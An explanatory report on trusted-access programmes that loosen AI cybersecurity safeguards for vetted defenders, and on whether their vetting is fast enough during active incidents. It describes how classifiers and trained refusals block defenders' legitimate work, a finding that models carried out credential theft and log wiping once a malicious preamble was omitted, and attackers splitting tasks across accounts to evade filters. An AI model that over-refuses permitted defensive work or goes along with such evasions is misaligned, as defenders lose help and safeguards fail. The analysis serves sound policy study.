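# Trusted-access programmes for AI cyber capabilities and their speed during active incidents

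## Why AI models block security work, and what incident responders need from them

In a trusted-access programme, an AI company vets people or organisations and then relaxes, for those it approves, the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with certain kinds of cybersecurity work. OpenAI runs one as part of its Daybreak range of security products, and Anthropic runs the *Cyber Verification Program*. These programmes exist because breaking into a computer system and defending it require much the same knowledge, so safeguards meant to stop intruders also block defenders.

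Many of those people rely on hosted models, which run on servers belonging to the provider or a cloud company. Users reach them through an app or an API (a connection for sending requests from other software). According to *The safety penalty* (2026), an essay from Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence arm of the networking company Cisco, most security teams cannot afford the computing power, talent and research needed to build and run a top model themselves. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) others can download and run. Such a model is self-hosted when an organisation runs it on infrastructure it controls. The provider of a hosted model decides what it may help with and can change those rules, while an organisation that hosts its own model makes that choice alone.

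Providers have reasons to be cautious. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Giving every customer unrestricted access to that capability would also give it to criminals.

### Dual-use requests

A dual-use request is one whose answer could help either an attacker or a defender. Many such requests concern persistence, the methods an intruder uses to keep access to a machine, such as making malicious code start again whenever the machine does. A responder who finds a strange start-up script on a company server might ask a model, "How does this persistence mechanism work?", in order to remove it completely. An attacker might want the same information in order to install one. *Defensive Refusal Bias*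 (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses the responder's question as an example of the problem and points out that an attacker can ask it in exactly the same words.

Defenders' ordinary work includes analysing malware, studying exploits to judge how far the damage reaches, disabling persistence after a break-in, and taking apart an attacker's tools to recognise them next time (Campbell, 2026, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*).

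The wording of a request carries some information. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, then adds an instruction to write an exploit for whatever turns up, and finally one to find targets on the internet and attack them. Each addition asks the model to carry out more of an attack. But the plain scan could be a routine check or the first step of a breach, and the paper concludes that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone.

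Asking users to state their purpose is of limited help, because anyone can claim to have permission. Attackers make such claims too, and models have often accepted them, according to Cisco Talos research covered in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* Claiming permission may even work against honest defenders, since Campbell and colleagues found that the models they tested, all released in 2024, refused more often when a user claimed authority.

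Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of which security work it allows and blocks on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It has since released newer models.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, tampering with logs, moving stolen data out | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, exploit development, moving from one compromised machine to the next | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
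| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering, patching | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Incident response is in the bottom row, so under the table a responder needs no special permission. But responders work with material from the top two rows, because somebody else has just carried out those activities on their network. The table classes reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does) as benign and debugging malware as prohibited, yet requests for the two can look very similar. Anthropic is more cautious on the support page for its verification programme, which it updated in October 2026. There it warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, and invites professionals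 whose work is blocked this way to apply to Anthropic.

### Trained refusal and classifier block

Two mechanisms can stop a request on a hosted model. In a refusal, the model declines because its developer trained it to decline requests of that kind. In a classifier block, a separate filter stops the exchange, whatever the model would have done. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that check both what the user asks and what the model produces. OpenAI also combines both mechanisms, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). A false refusal occurs when either mechanism stops legitimate work.

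A model can refuse only part of a request. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a form of training called safe-completions, which lets the model answer a dual-use question in general terms while withholding the detail that would make the answer dangerous. This is a sensible compromise for a curious member of the public, but a general answer may be little more useful than a refusal to a responder who needs to know which file to delete.

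The trade-off in the classifiers is more deliberate. Anthropic sets them to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this zone the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch, accepting that more harmless requests would fall inside it. At the redeployment, requests that triggered the classifiers went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra and warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Both companies knowingly accepted some false refusals. Better engineering can reduce the number, but the companies will still have to choose how many to accept.

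Neither layer can establish who is asking or who owns the system concerned, because both work from the content of a conversation, or at most from several conversations on one account. A server's address in a log looks the same whether the person pasting it runs that server or has just broken into it. Providers do know something about their customers, and OpenAI's models refuse a wider range of security requests on accounts that the company judges to be higher risk. But judging an account to be lower risk doesn't prove that its holder has authority over a particular machine.

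In the opinion piece *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, Milner and Weinberger of the security company Echo say that attack and defence differ in who issues a command, which system that person controls and what authority they have. Those facts lie outside the prompt. Anthropic says much the same of high-risk dual use, where legitimate and harmful work differ in who does it and under what authorisation. Somebody has to check these things by other means, which vetting attempts to do.

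### From detection to recovery

Incident response is the work of detecting, analysing, containing and recovering from an intrusion. An incident is active while the intrusion is under way or its extent is unknown. The standard American guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It groups the work under Detect, Respond and Recover, and treats preparation as a broader, continuous activity.

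To detect incidents, security teams use tools that record logins, network traffic, software changes and other activity. No team could read all these records, so software filters them before an analyst looks at them. The team then decides whether the suspicious events amount to an incident. A language model can read alerts and pick out the few that are related. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, first noticed an intrusion this way in July 2026, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

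Responders then analyse the intrusion to work out what happened, in what order, on which machines and through which weakness. They also search the rest of the network for indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a file or a network address, that point to the same intruder. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave the intrusion running unnoticed on other machines. This work requires slow reading, and a model can do much of it. It can rebuild a timeline from logs, explain what a piece of malicious code does, extract the indicators and list the passwords and access keys that the intruder touched. Hugging Face also used a model to separate real damage from decoy activity.

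Containment means keeping the intrusion from spreading, for example by cutting a compromised machine off from the network. Eradication means removing what the intruder left behind, which includes deleting malware, disabling hijacked accounts and closing the hole that let the intruder in. During this work, a model can draft firewall rules or help tighten a system's settings, and student defenders asked for help with both in prompts that Campbell and colleagues collected at a competition. Some teams delay containment on purpose to watch an intruder, but Nelson and colleagues caution that the intruder may use the time to gain wider access or compromise further systems. An unplanned delay carries the same risk. A team also cannot revoke a stolen key it does not know about, so a model that stops helping during analysis can delay containment too.

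In recovery, the organisation restores systems from clean backups or rebuilds them, installs patches, changes passwords and confirms that everything works. Response and recovery usually took a day or two when the institute issued the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, but Nelson and colleagues now speak of weeks or months. Help that arrives too late to contain an intrusion may therefore still be useful for repairing the damage. OpenAI includes checking patches, malware analysis and incident response among the main uses of the tier it recommends to most security teams.

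For most of this work, a model needs the evidence itself, and a summary is rarely enough. Hugging Face reports that its log analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of command and control, the channel an intruder uses to direct compromised machines. Hosted models blocked those requests. A responder probably couldn't tone such material down, because the hostile parts are the ones that need explaining.

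The same evidence often contains secrets. Incident records can describe weaknesses that the intruder exploited, recent data breaches and employees under suspicion, so Nelson and colleagues recommend restricting these records to authorised personnel. Logs may also contain working passwords. Sending this evidence to a hosted model gives another company access to it, even if the responder has permission to ask the model more sensitive questions.

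### Three routes, and the question of time

A defender who wants to avoid being turned away in the middle of an incident has three main routes.

In a trusted-access programme, the defender keeps using a hosted model and asks the provider to loosen its safeguards. The provider checks the applicant's identity and work, then grants a level of permission, usually one of several tiers.

Defenders can self-host an open-weight model on infrastructure they control, so that no outside company can block their requests. Cisco Talos notes that this requires scarce, expensive hardware and specialists whom most security teams do not employ.

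A static allow list names users, organisations or uses that are approved in advance and not reassessed for each request or incident. The first release of Claude Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came close to this. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for defensive security work.

The first of these routes, vetted access, may be too slow for a defender already under attack. Anthropic aims to send applicants a decision, or a request for more information, within seven business days, and a defender in an active incident may not have even one. Milner and Weinberger argue that organisations cannot put the right AI tools together once an attack has begun. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from its own case and advised defenders to have a capable self-hosted model vetted and ready beforehand. The same reasoning applies to vetted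 access. An organisation approved a month before an intrusion can start work immediately if the approval covers the model and task it needs, but one that first learns of the programme from a block message has to apply during the attack.

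## Design proposals for giving vetted defenders more access

Researchers proposed schemes for vetting defenders before AI companies began running them, and these early designs mostly assumed that a company would choose its defenders before an incident. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) described the general idea that a developer can sort people into "access groups", such as governments, auditors, researchers and the public, and give each group a different kind of access to a model. A report published in May 2025 developed a version for cybersecurity, called differential access. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write that report, define differential access in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) as a strategy to tilt the balance towards defence by shaping who can use advanced AI cyber capabilities.

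### Three approaches to access

The 2025 report argued that when developers decided what to release, they asked what harm a capability could do but seldom whether important defenders could use it safely. Blocking everyone doesn't keep the capability from determined attackers, who can use open models slightly behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or build their own. Defenders go without, and the report calls the resulting gap an "offensive overhang". It proposes a choice of three approaches, with stricter ones for more capable models.

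| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with extra encouragement for chosen defenders | Basic login and light monitoring |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Verified defenders, in tiers | Identity checks that become stricter with capability, and tracking of use |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that give small criminal groups the power of a state | A few selected defenders | Background checks, contractual security commitments and full monitoring |

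To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's cybersecurity skill from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state), on a scale the report takes from the UK AI Security Institute. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area of skill. The developer then rates possible users by maturity (how secure they are and how readily they can adopt new tools) and criticality (how much the rest of society depends on them).

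Today's trusted-access programmes most resemble the middle approach. In the report's sample tiers, major software suppliers and security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers get reduced safeguards. They can use the model to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw) but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the standard safeguards.

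A typical victim would fall into that last group. The report recommends advanced access only for organisations that meet baseline criteria, including a record of resolving security incidents and established oversight of how staff use AI. A school district dealing with its first ransomware attack would probably meet neither of these criteria. The report notes that schools, water utilities and hospitals are frequent targets with few resources, and proposes reaching many of them through the companies that protect them. It lists incident-response and forensics firms and national computer emergency teams among the defenders who should have priority for detection and response capabilities. A small organisation would then benefit from the model through a contractor, without having access itself.

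### From application to monitoring

The report divides admitting a defender into three steps: application, authorisation and authentication. In the application, the defender explains who it is and, for higher levels of access, what it wants to do and which employees will do it. The developer or a third party then checks those claims before authorising access. This may include verifying the organisation's legal status, assessing its security practices and running background checks on named staff. Approved users authenticate with a password and a hardware security key each time they log in. For the riskiest models, the report suggests allowing access only from secured terminals in controlled facilities.

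Authentication takes seconds, so it adds almost no delay during an incident. How long authorisation takes depends on the checks required, and the report warns that administering managed access could slow legitimate defenders down. Approval may also lapse. The report suggests that developers could require regular revalidation, or grant access only until the defender finishes a particular job. An organisation approved to find flaws in one product might therefore discover during a breach that its permission has expired or doesn't cover malware analysis.

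Capability controls determine what an approved user can do. Some apply to all uses of the model, such as limits on the number of requests or on how much text it can consider at once. Others are specific to security work, such as permission to use a command line or connect the model to log-analysis tools. Both kinds could matter to a responder with millions of log entries, who may need a higher request limit as much as a looser classifier.

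The report describes two ways of adjusting these controls. In "defensive acceleration", the developer offers chosen defenders more computing power or technical help without waiting for a request. In "conditional capability extension", a defender asks the developer to ease a restriction for a specific, justified use, and the developer evaluates the case before agreeing. This is the closest the design comes to an emergency request, but the defender must still wait for the evaluation before getting access.

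After admitting customers, the developer can monitor how often they use the model, when they log in, and what they send and receive. The content of these exchanges is the most useful for detecting misuse, but it also includes what defenders most want to protect, such as details of their security systems and their customers' data. The report suggests technical remedies such as homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to analyse data without decrypting it.

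### Authorised researchers and the "rapid response force"

The report ends with four sample schemes. Scheme A would help start-ups and established vendors build security products for critical infrastructure. Schemes B and C both use managed access. In Scheme D, whoever controls an extremely capable model would keep it private and run simulated attacks for others as a service.

Scheme B is meant for independent security researchers. Most users would have a base model that automatically blocks dual-use requests, such as one for a proof-of-concept exploit. Researchers who passed an identity check at sign-up could make those requests, but would authenticate again whenever they used the advanced features. Because the scheme could include tens of thousands of skilled people, the report suggests detailed activity logs and multi-factor login to catch anyone using a stolen account. It also suggests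 that governments could give liability protection to developers that run such a scheme with suitable safeguards, since a company may otherwise hesitate to unlock exploit writing for so many people it doesn't know.

The scheme depends on one technology to identify trusted people and another to recognise dual-use requests, even when users try to trick it. If the second misses such requests, attackers can get help without a trusted researcher's account. If it flags too many requests, ordinary defenders lose help that the scheme was not meant to restrict.

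Scheme C, a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", addresses the slow repair of software. Keystone defenders are mature organisations on which a great many others depend, such as Apple or the security company CrowdStrike. After a supplier learns of a flaw, it has to write and test a patch, and then users have to install it. According to the report, this takes weeks or months in good cases and years in bad ones. It cites EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency used from at least 2012 until it was disclosed and the flaw was patched in 2017. If AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws faster, this process becomes too slow for products with millions or billions of users.

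Under Scheme C, AI developers would form a small, trusted coalition of these organisations and give its members capable models. Members would look for flaws in their own software before releasing it, speed up patching and experiment with better tools for detecting threats. They would also search their own systems for signs of compromise, which is the task closest to incident response. The developers would convene the members beforehand, check their identities and perhaps remove the models' skills in other dangerous fields, such as biology. Governments might need to protect the coalition from antitrust claims, because competitors would be working together.

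"Rapid response" here means finding and fixing flaws faster than attackers can use them. A member that suffered a breach would already have a capable model, but an outsider would gain nothing directly, because the scheme has no procedure for admitting a new organisation during an attack. Ee and Kraprayoon compare Anthropic's Project Glasswing to this scheme, and say both are meant to give members a head start in repairing their own code.

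By 2026 they also put more emphasis on the limits of such a head start. Managed access gives defenders time, they argue, but past trends suggest that open-weight models trail the best models by only about eight months. Defenders need staff, money and working tools as well as permission, and an organisation can rarely use a new capability as soon as it arrives. This is a serious objection to relying on emergency access, because even if a provider approved a hospital within an hour, somebody there would have to know how to connect the model to the hospital's logs and check its conclusions.

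In their policy memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt criticise company-run programmes for concentrating on finding vulnerabilities. They want the US government to negotiate access to developers' current and future models on behalf of federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Organisations covered by such an agreement might not need to apply for access during an incident, because the government could have arranged it years earlier.

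### Judging the request by its content

Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, propose doing without an application and judging each request on its technical substance, regardless of who sends it or what purpose they give. To show the problem with relying on stated purposes, they describe a request to search cloud storage for files with names such as "password", download them and wipe the activity logs. Three leading models complied with this request but refused it when it opened with an openly malicious preamble, so an attacker only had to leave the preamble out.

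The framework rates each request on five dimensions. To develop it, security experts labelled sample requests, looked for pairs that had identical labels but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the dimensions until they found no obvious counterexamples. One sample request, which an incident responder might plausibly make, is to compare a network traffic log with known malicious addresses, identify possible intrusion attempts, and report their sources and times.

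| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the log request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is hostile | Negligible |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the model's answer demonstrates | Apprentice, or one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Significant |
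| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Quite common |

Linder and colleagues rated the defensive benefit, and this report assigned the other four ratings using their category definitions. A provider can base an access policy on such ratings. The strictest example in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The log request easily meets both conditions, so a responder would get an answer immediately, even without being enrolled in a trusted-access programme.

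The strict policy treats requests about persistence less favourably. It would refuse, for example, a sample request for all the ways to make a script run automatically when somebody logs in to Windows. A responder needs much of the same information to know where to look for an intruder's start-up script. The experts rated the request's offensive risk low and said that defenders ask such things quite often, but they rated its defensive benefit negligible. Elsewhere, the paper credits the same request with "meaningful defensive relevance", so a single rating can decide whether a defender gets an answer. The paper acknowledges that the strict policy would block many useful defensive requests, and it offers more permissive policies without recommending any.

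The frequency dimension could also count against responders, because it treats unusual requests as a weak sign of bad intent and serious incidents produce unusual requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that many legitimate tasks are rare and suggest replacing expert guesses with collected data. If those data were collected mostly outside emergencies, they would still under-represent emergency work.

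The framework also faces practical obstacles. People labelled the samples by hand, but a live service would need software to do it in moments. Even experts disagreed, for example on how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows servers store account credentials for a whole network. The framework assesses each request separately, so an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking requests. The paper cites GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real case of this weakness, and recommends adding controls that analyse many requests together.

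### What identity and content can each settle

An attacker can send the same request as an incident responder, so a provider that loosens a content rule for responders also loosens it for attackers. An identity check can distinguish them if the provider completed it before the request and the person making the request is the one who passed it.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the weaknesses of vetting: applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, legitimate organisations contain hostile insiders, and manual checks are hard to scale. It adds that smaller organisations may lack the staff or money to meet strict requirements.

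Stolen accounts are a particular danger during an active incident because the intruder may already have the victim's passwords, possibly including the one for its AI service. A provider therefore has good reason to distrust an approved account at a breached company, even though it is the account the company's defenders most need. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that limiting powerful models to selected defenders makes those models a valuable target, and that the programmes' security depends partly on each partner. A hardware key reduces the risk because a thief who has only the password cannot log in, but it doesn't help much if the intruder controls a computer on which an approved employee has already logged in.

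Some identity checks are quick, such as the automated verification OpenAI has offered to individuals since February 2026. Establishing that someone is a competent defender with authority over the affected systems takes more evidence than proving that a named person exists, and that evidence is harder to check automatically.

Attackers can also get around content rules. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they can split a forbidden task across several accounts, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss the connection.

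The two methods work better together, as their proponents largely accept. Scheme B needs a content filter to decide which requests require a trusted user. Linder and colleagues suggest writing a different content policy for each level of verification and allowing partial answers as well as full compliance or refusal. OpenAI combined the two methods when it released GPT-5.5. According to Lawfare, the company made the model available to all its customers with safeguards, then relaxed those safeguards for security workers who verified their identity.

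The default policy is the most important part of such a combination for a defender with no prior approval. If the content rules allow log analysis, explanations of malware and advice on removing it, most responders can begin work without being vetted. Vetting then matters for the smaller set of tasks that are too dangerous to allow for everyone, such as reproducing the intruder's exploit to test whether a patch works. Each useful task that the default policy blocks increases the number of people who need vetting.

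### Accreditation by a third party

When AI companies vet defenders separately, a defender approved by one may have to start again with another. That could matter during an incident if the first company's model goes offline, handles the task badly or blocks it despite the approval.

The 2025 report suggests that an independent body could accredit people as qualified security experts, so that developers would not have to judge them. Its reasons are that such a body may know more about the profession and that a developer has a conflict of interest when the applicant is also a competitor. The accreditation would also have the advantage of being portable if several providers agreed to accept it.

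In a proposal published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees argue that individual companies should not decide alone who gets early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Their example is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people who find a software flaw give its maker time to repair it, following procedures that both sides know. A public framework for model access would have to settle who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who writes the rules. Common rules would let an organisation prepare one set of evidence for several providers. They would not create a portable credential, because each provider could still insist on checking the evidence itself.

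CREST, an international not-for-profit body, already accredits security firms by reviewing their services, security practices, governance and staff competence. Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* describes a route on which firms aim for full accreditation within two or four years, depending on where they start. Since 28 July 2026, CREST has also offered to assess how firms use AI in their services, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026). That assessment is meant to build trust in the firms' services, so an AI company would have to decide separately whether to accept it as grounds for relaxing a model's safeguards.

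Providers would also have to agree on what an accreditation allows its holder to do. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* examined a related field, access for outside evaluators, regulators and researchers, and found fragmented arrangements and no shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards. If one company let approved users write exploits and another only let them analyse exploits, the same certificate would grant different permissions at each. Providers would also need a shared way to revoke a shared credential, because anyone who stole it could use it with every provider that accepted it.

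Accreditation therefore looks most practical for established incident-response firms, which serve many clients and can spread the effort over years. A company that has just discovered a breach could not get accredited in time. It could instead hire an accredited firm, if the firm had staff available and its model access covered work on clients' systems.

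## What the programmes' own rules say about admission and waiting times

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which defenders to admit, and both publish rules for applicants. Anthropic gives target times for its decisions, the shortest being two days. OpenAI describes the steps of its process but does not publish how long they take. In both programmes, defenders may have to complete several more steps after approval, some of which can take longer than the decision.

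### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, while researchers and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The identity check required a photo of a government-issued document, which the verification company Persona processed (Willison, 2026).

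In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model could examine a compiled program for signs of malware without its source code, a common task in incident response. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. To join the wider programme, individuals verified themselves online and companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

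In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named its first participants, most of which were large companies such as Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike and NVIDIA. OpenAI acknowledged that many organisations have no round-the-clock team to deal with an incident disclosed on a Friday night, and responded with $10 million in API credits, which first went to four security companies. The credits lower the cost of using a model, but they don't help an unvetted organisation get past the safeguards during such an incident.

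OpenAI first used the name Daybreak in May, for a broader initiative that combined its models with Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation*, 2026). It now uses the name for the access programme too. Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work, including incident response, and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and exploit development.

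On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Only selected Red customers can use it so far. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity capability "Critical", a level above its predecessor's, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

### What approval changes on OpenAI's models

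Approval for Blue doesn't affect every model. OpenAI set out the position in November as follows.

| Model | Without approval | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
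| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A responder with Blue therefore has to choose between an older model with looser safeguards and a newer one with the same safeguards as for any other customer. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, a Vanguard USA article that drew on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that some unnamed security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The account is second-hand, but the table shows that Blue does not loosen restrictions on the newest general models.

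Even on the older models, Blue relaxes only part of the protection. When OpenAI introduced the tier, it said that Blue removes the system-level filters that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. A responder who needs an advanced working exploit will therefore probably get no further with Blue than without it. The test did not cover log analysis or malware removal.

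In an example from May, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to write a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With standard safeguards, either a filter blocked the request or the model offered defensive help instead, such as a version scanner. With trusted access, the model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked on it. A responder could use such a set-up to check that a patch fixes the flaw an intruder used. The model still declined to try the exploit on a live website, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to.

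OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists persistence and credential theft among the malicious activities that the company would continue to block for approved defenders. It lists malware analysis as permitted, but that work often involves questions about both, so approved defenders may still have some requests blocked.

### Applying to OpenAI

Individuals can apply only for Blue. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords with stronger sign-in methods. They need at least two of these methods, including a physical FIDO2 security key. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Applicants can start the identity check only after completing these steps.

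Somebody who already owns a suitable key might finish the whole checklist in one sitting. Immediate approval would then be a strong counterexample to the claim that vetting is too slow for an active incident. OpenAI's automated identity check makes immediate approval plausible, but the company warns that it reviews requests and that finishing the checklist doesn't guarantee access. It gives no approval time, so the speed of the individual route is unknown. For somebody without a key, the process can take as long as it takes to buy one.

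Many employees cannot use this route with their work accounts, because OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts or on accounts tied to an email domain that a company has verified and claimed. An employee could apply with a personal account, but would then put the company's incident data into an account the company doesn't control.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for companies. The company fills in an intake form about itself and the work it wants to do. Persona then runs a Know Your Business check, emailing the contact named on the form to ask for evidence that the business is what it claims to be. After that, OpenAI itself checks the company's eligibility and suitability and decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. OpenAI sends an administrator a welcome email when the account is ready.

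OpenAI doesn't say how long any of these stages takes. Its form, *Request Daybreak Access*, warns that inaccurate or incomplete answers may cause delays or prevent a company from joining. An existing contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval. During an intrusion, a company that has shut down its mail server to contain the attack may not see Persona's emailed message. If the server is still running, the intruder may also have access to the mailbox.

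A failed identity check is difficult to correct. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. The system may now offer another attempt, but support staff still cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first admitted a small group of organisations that it had chosen. It introduced its Mythos model through Project Glasswing in April, a week before OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). TechTarget's *For CISOs, dawn of OpenAI Daybreak brings good and bad news* reported around 50 partner organisations.

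The *Cyber Verification Program*, by contrast, takes applications. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's original single level of access with three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, attack tools, exploit development | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
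| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | All paid plans | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

Incident response falls in the easiest tier to enter. This includes responders at most critical infrastructure operators, because running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. All three tiers cover the same models, including Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, but not Anthropic's Fable models. Even defenders in the lowest tier get looser safeguards on a recent, highly capable model. OpenAI currently reserves that kind of access for Red.

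The rules for every tier forbid mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, not those for biology or other fields.

### Evidence and review targets at Anthropic

To apply for Defense Access, an organisation provides its legal name, address and business registration number, describes its security work and verifies the identity of the person applying. An individual needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the secret codes that let software use a model) at least every seven days. Most established companies could probably gather all this within a day,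 unless their security controls don't meet these requirements.

Small mistakes can delay access longer than the paperwork does. Only an owner or administrator of the account may apply for an organisation, and nobody can edit or withdraw the application afterwards. Approval covers only one account. A company's Claude app account and its Claude Console account, which developers use to manage API access, count as separate organisations, so a company that applies from the wrong one has to start again or ask its account team for help. A rejected company must wait seven days before reapplying.

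Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house team must prove that its organisation runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. The organisation must attest to background checks and to using only devices it controls.

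A security firm can qualify for Anthropic's trusted-access programme with one credential in its own name, such as CREST accreditation or full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Anthropic still reviews the application and may reject it. Smaller firms without such a credential need at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work.

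For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is much shorter than the seven business days it has also given as a general figure. But Anthropic promises an email with either a decision or a request for more information, so it could meet the target by asking a question on the second day while the applicant continues to wait. It also doesn't say whether weekends count, which matters to an organisation that discovers an intrusion on a Friday evening. When a review takes longer than the target, Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need to reapply or contact support.

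Applicants can make follow-up questions less likely by providing evidence that reviewers can check for themselves. Anthropic recommends links to public registries or certificate issuers, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. A company that applies for Red Team Access but meets the requirements of the lower tier, Defense Access, gets the lower tier while the review continues, so applying for the higher tier need not delay permission for incident response.

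### Switching access on

On Anthropic's individual and Team plans, access starts automatically after approval. On most other products, an administrator has to assign it. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator creates or edits a custom role, assigns groups to it and grants them the tier. Staff with only a built-in role do not get access. In the Console, the administrator assigns the tier to a workspace. The workspace cannot be the default one, and it stays inactive until it meets all the security requirements.

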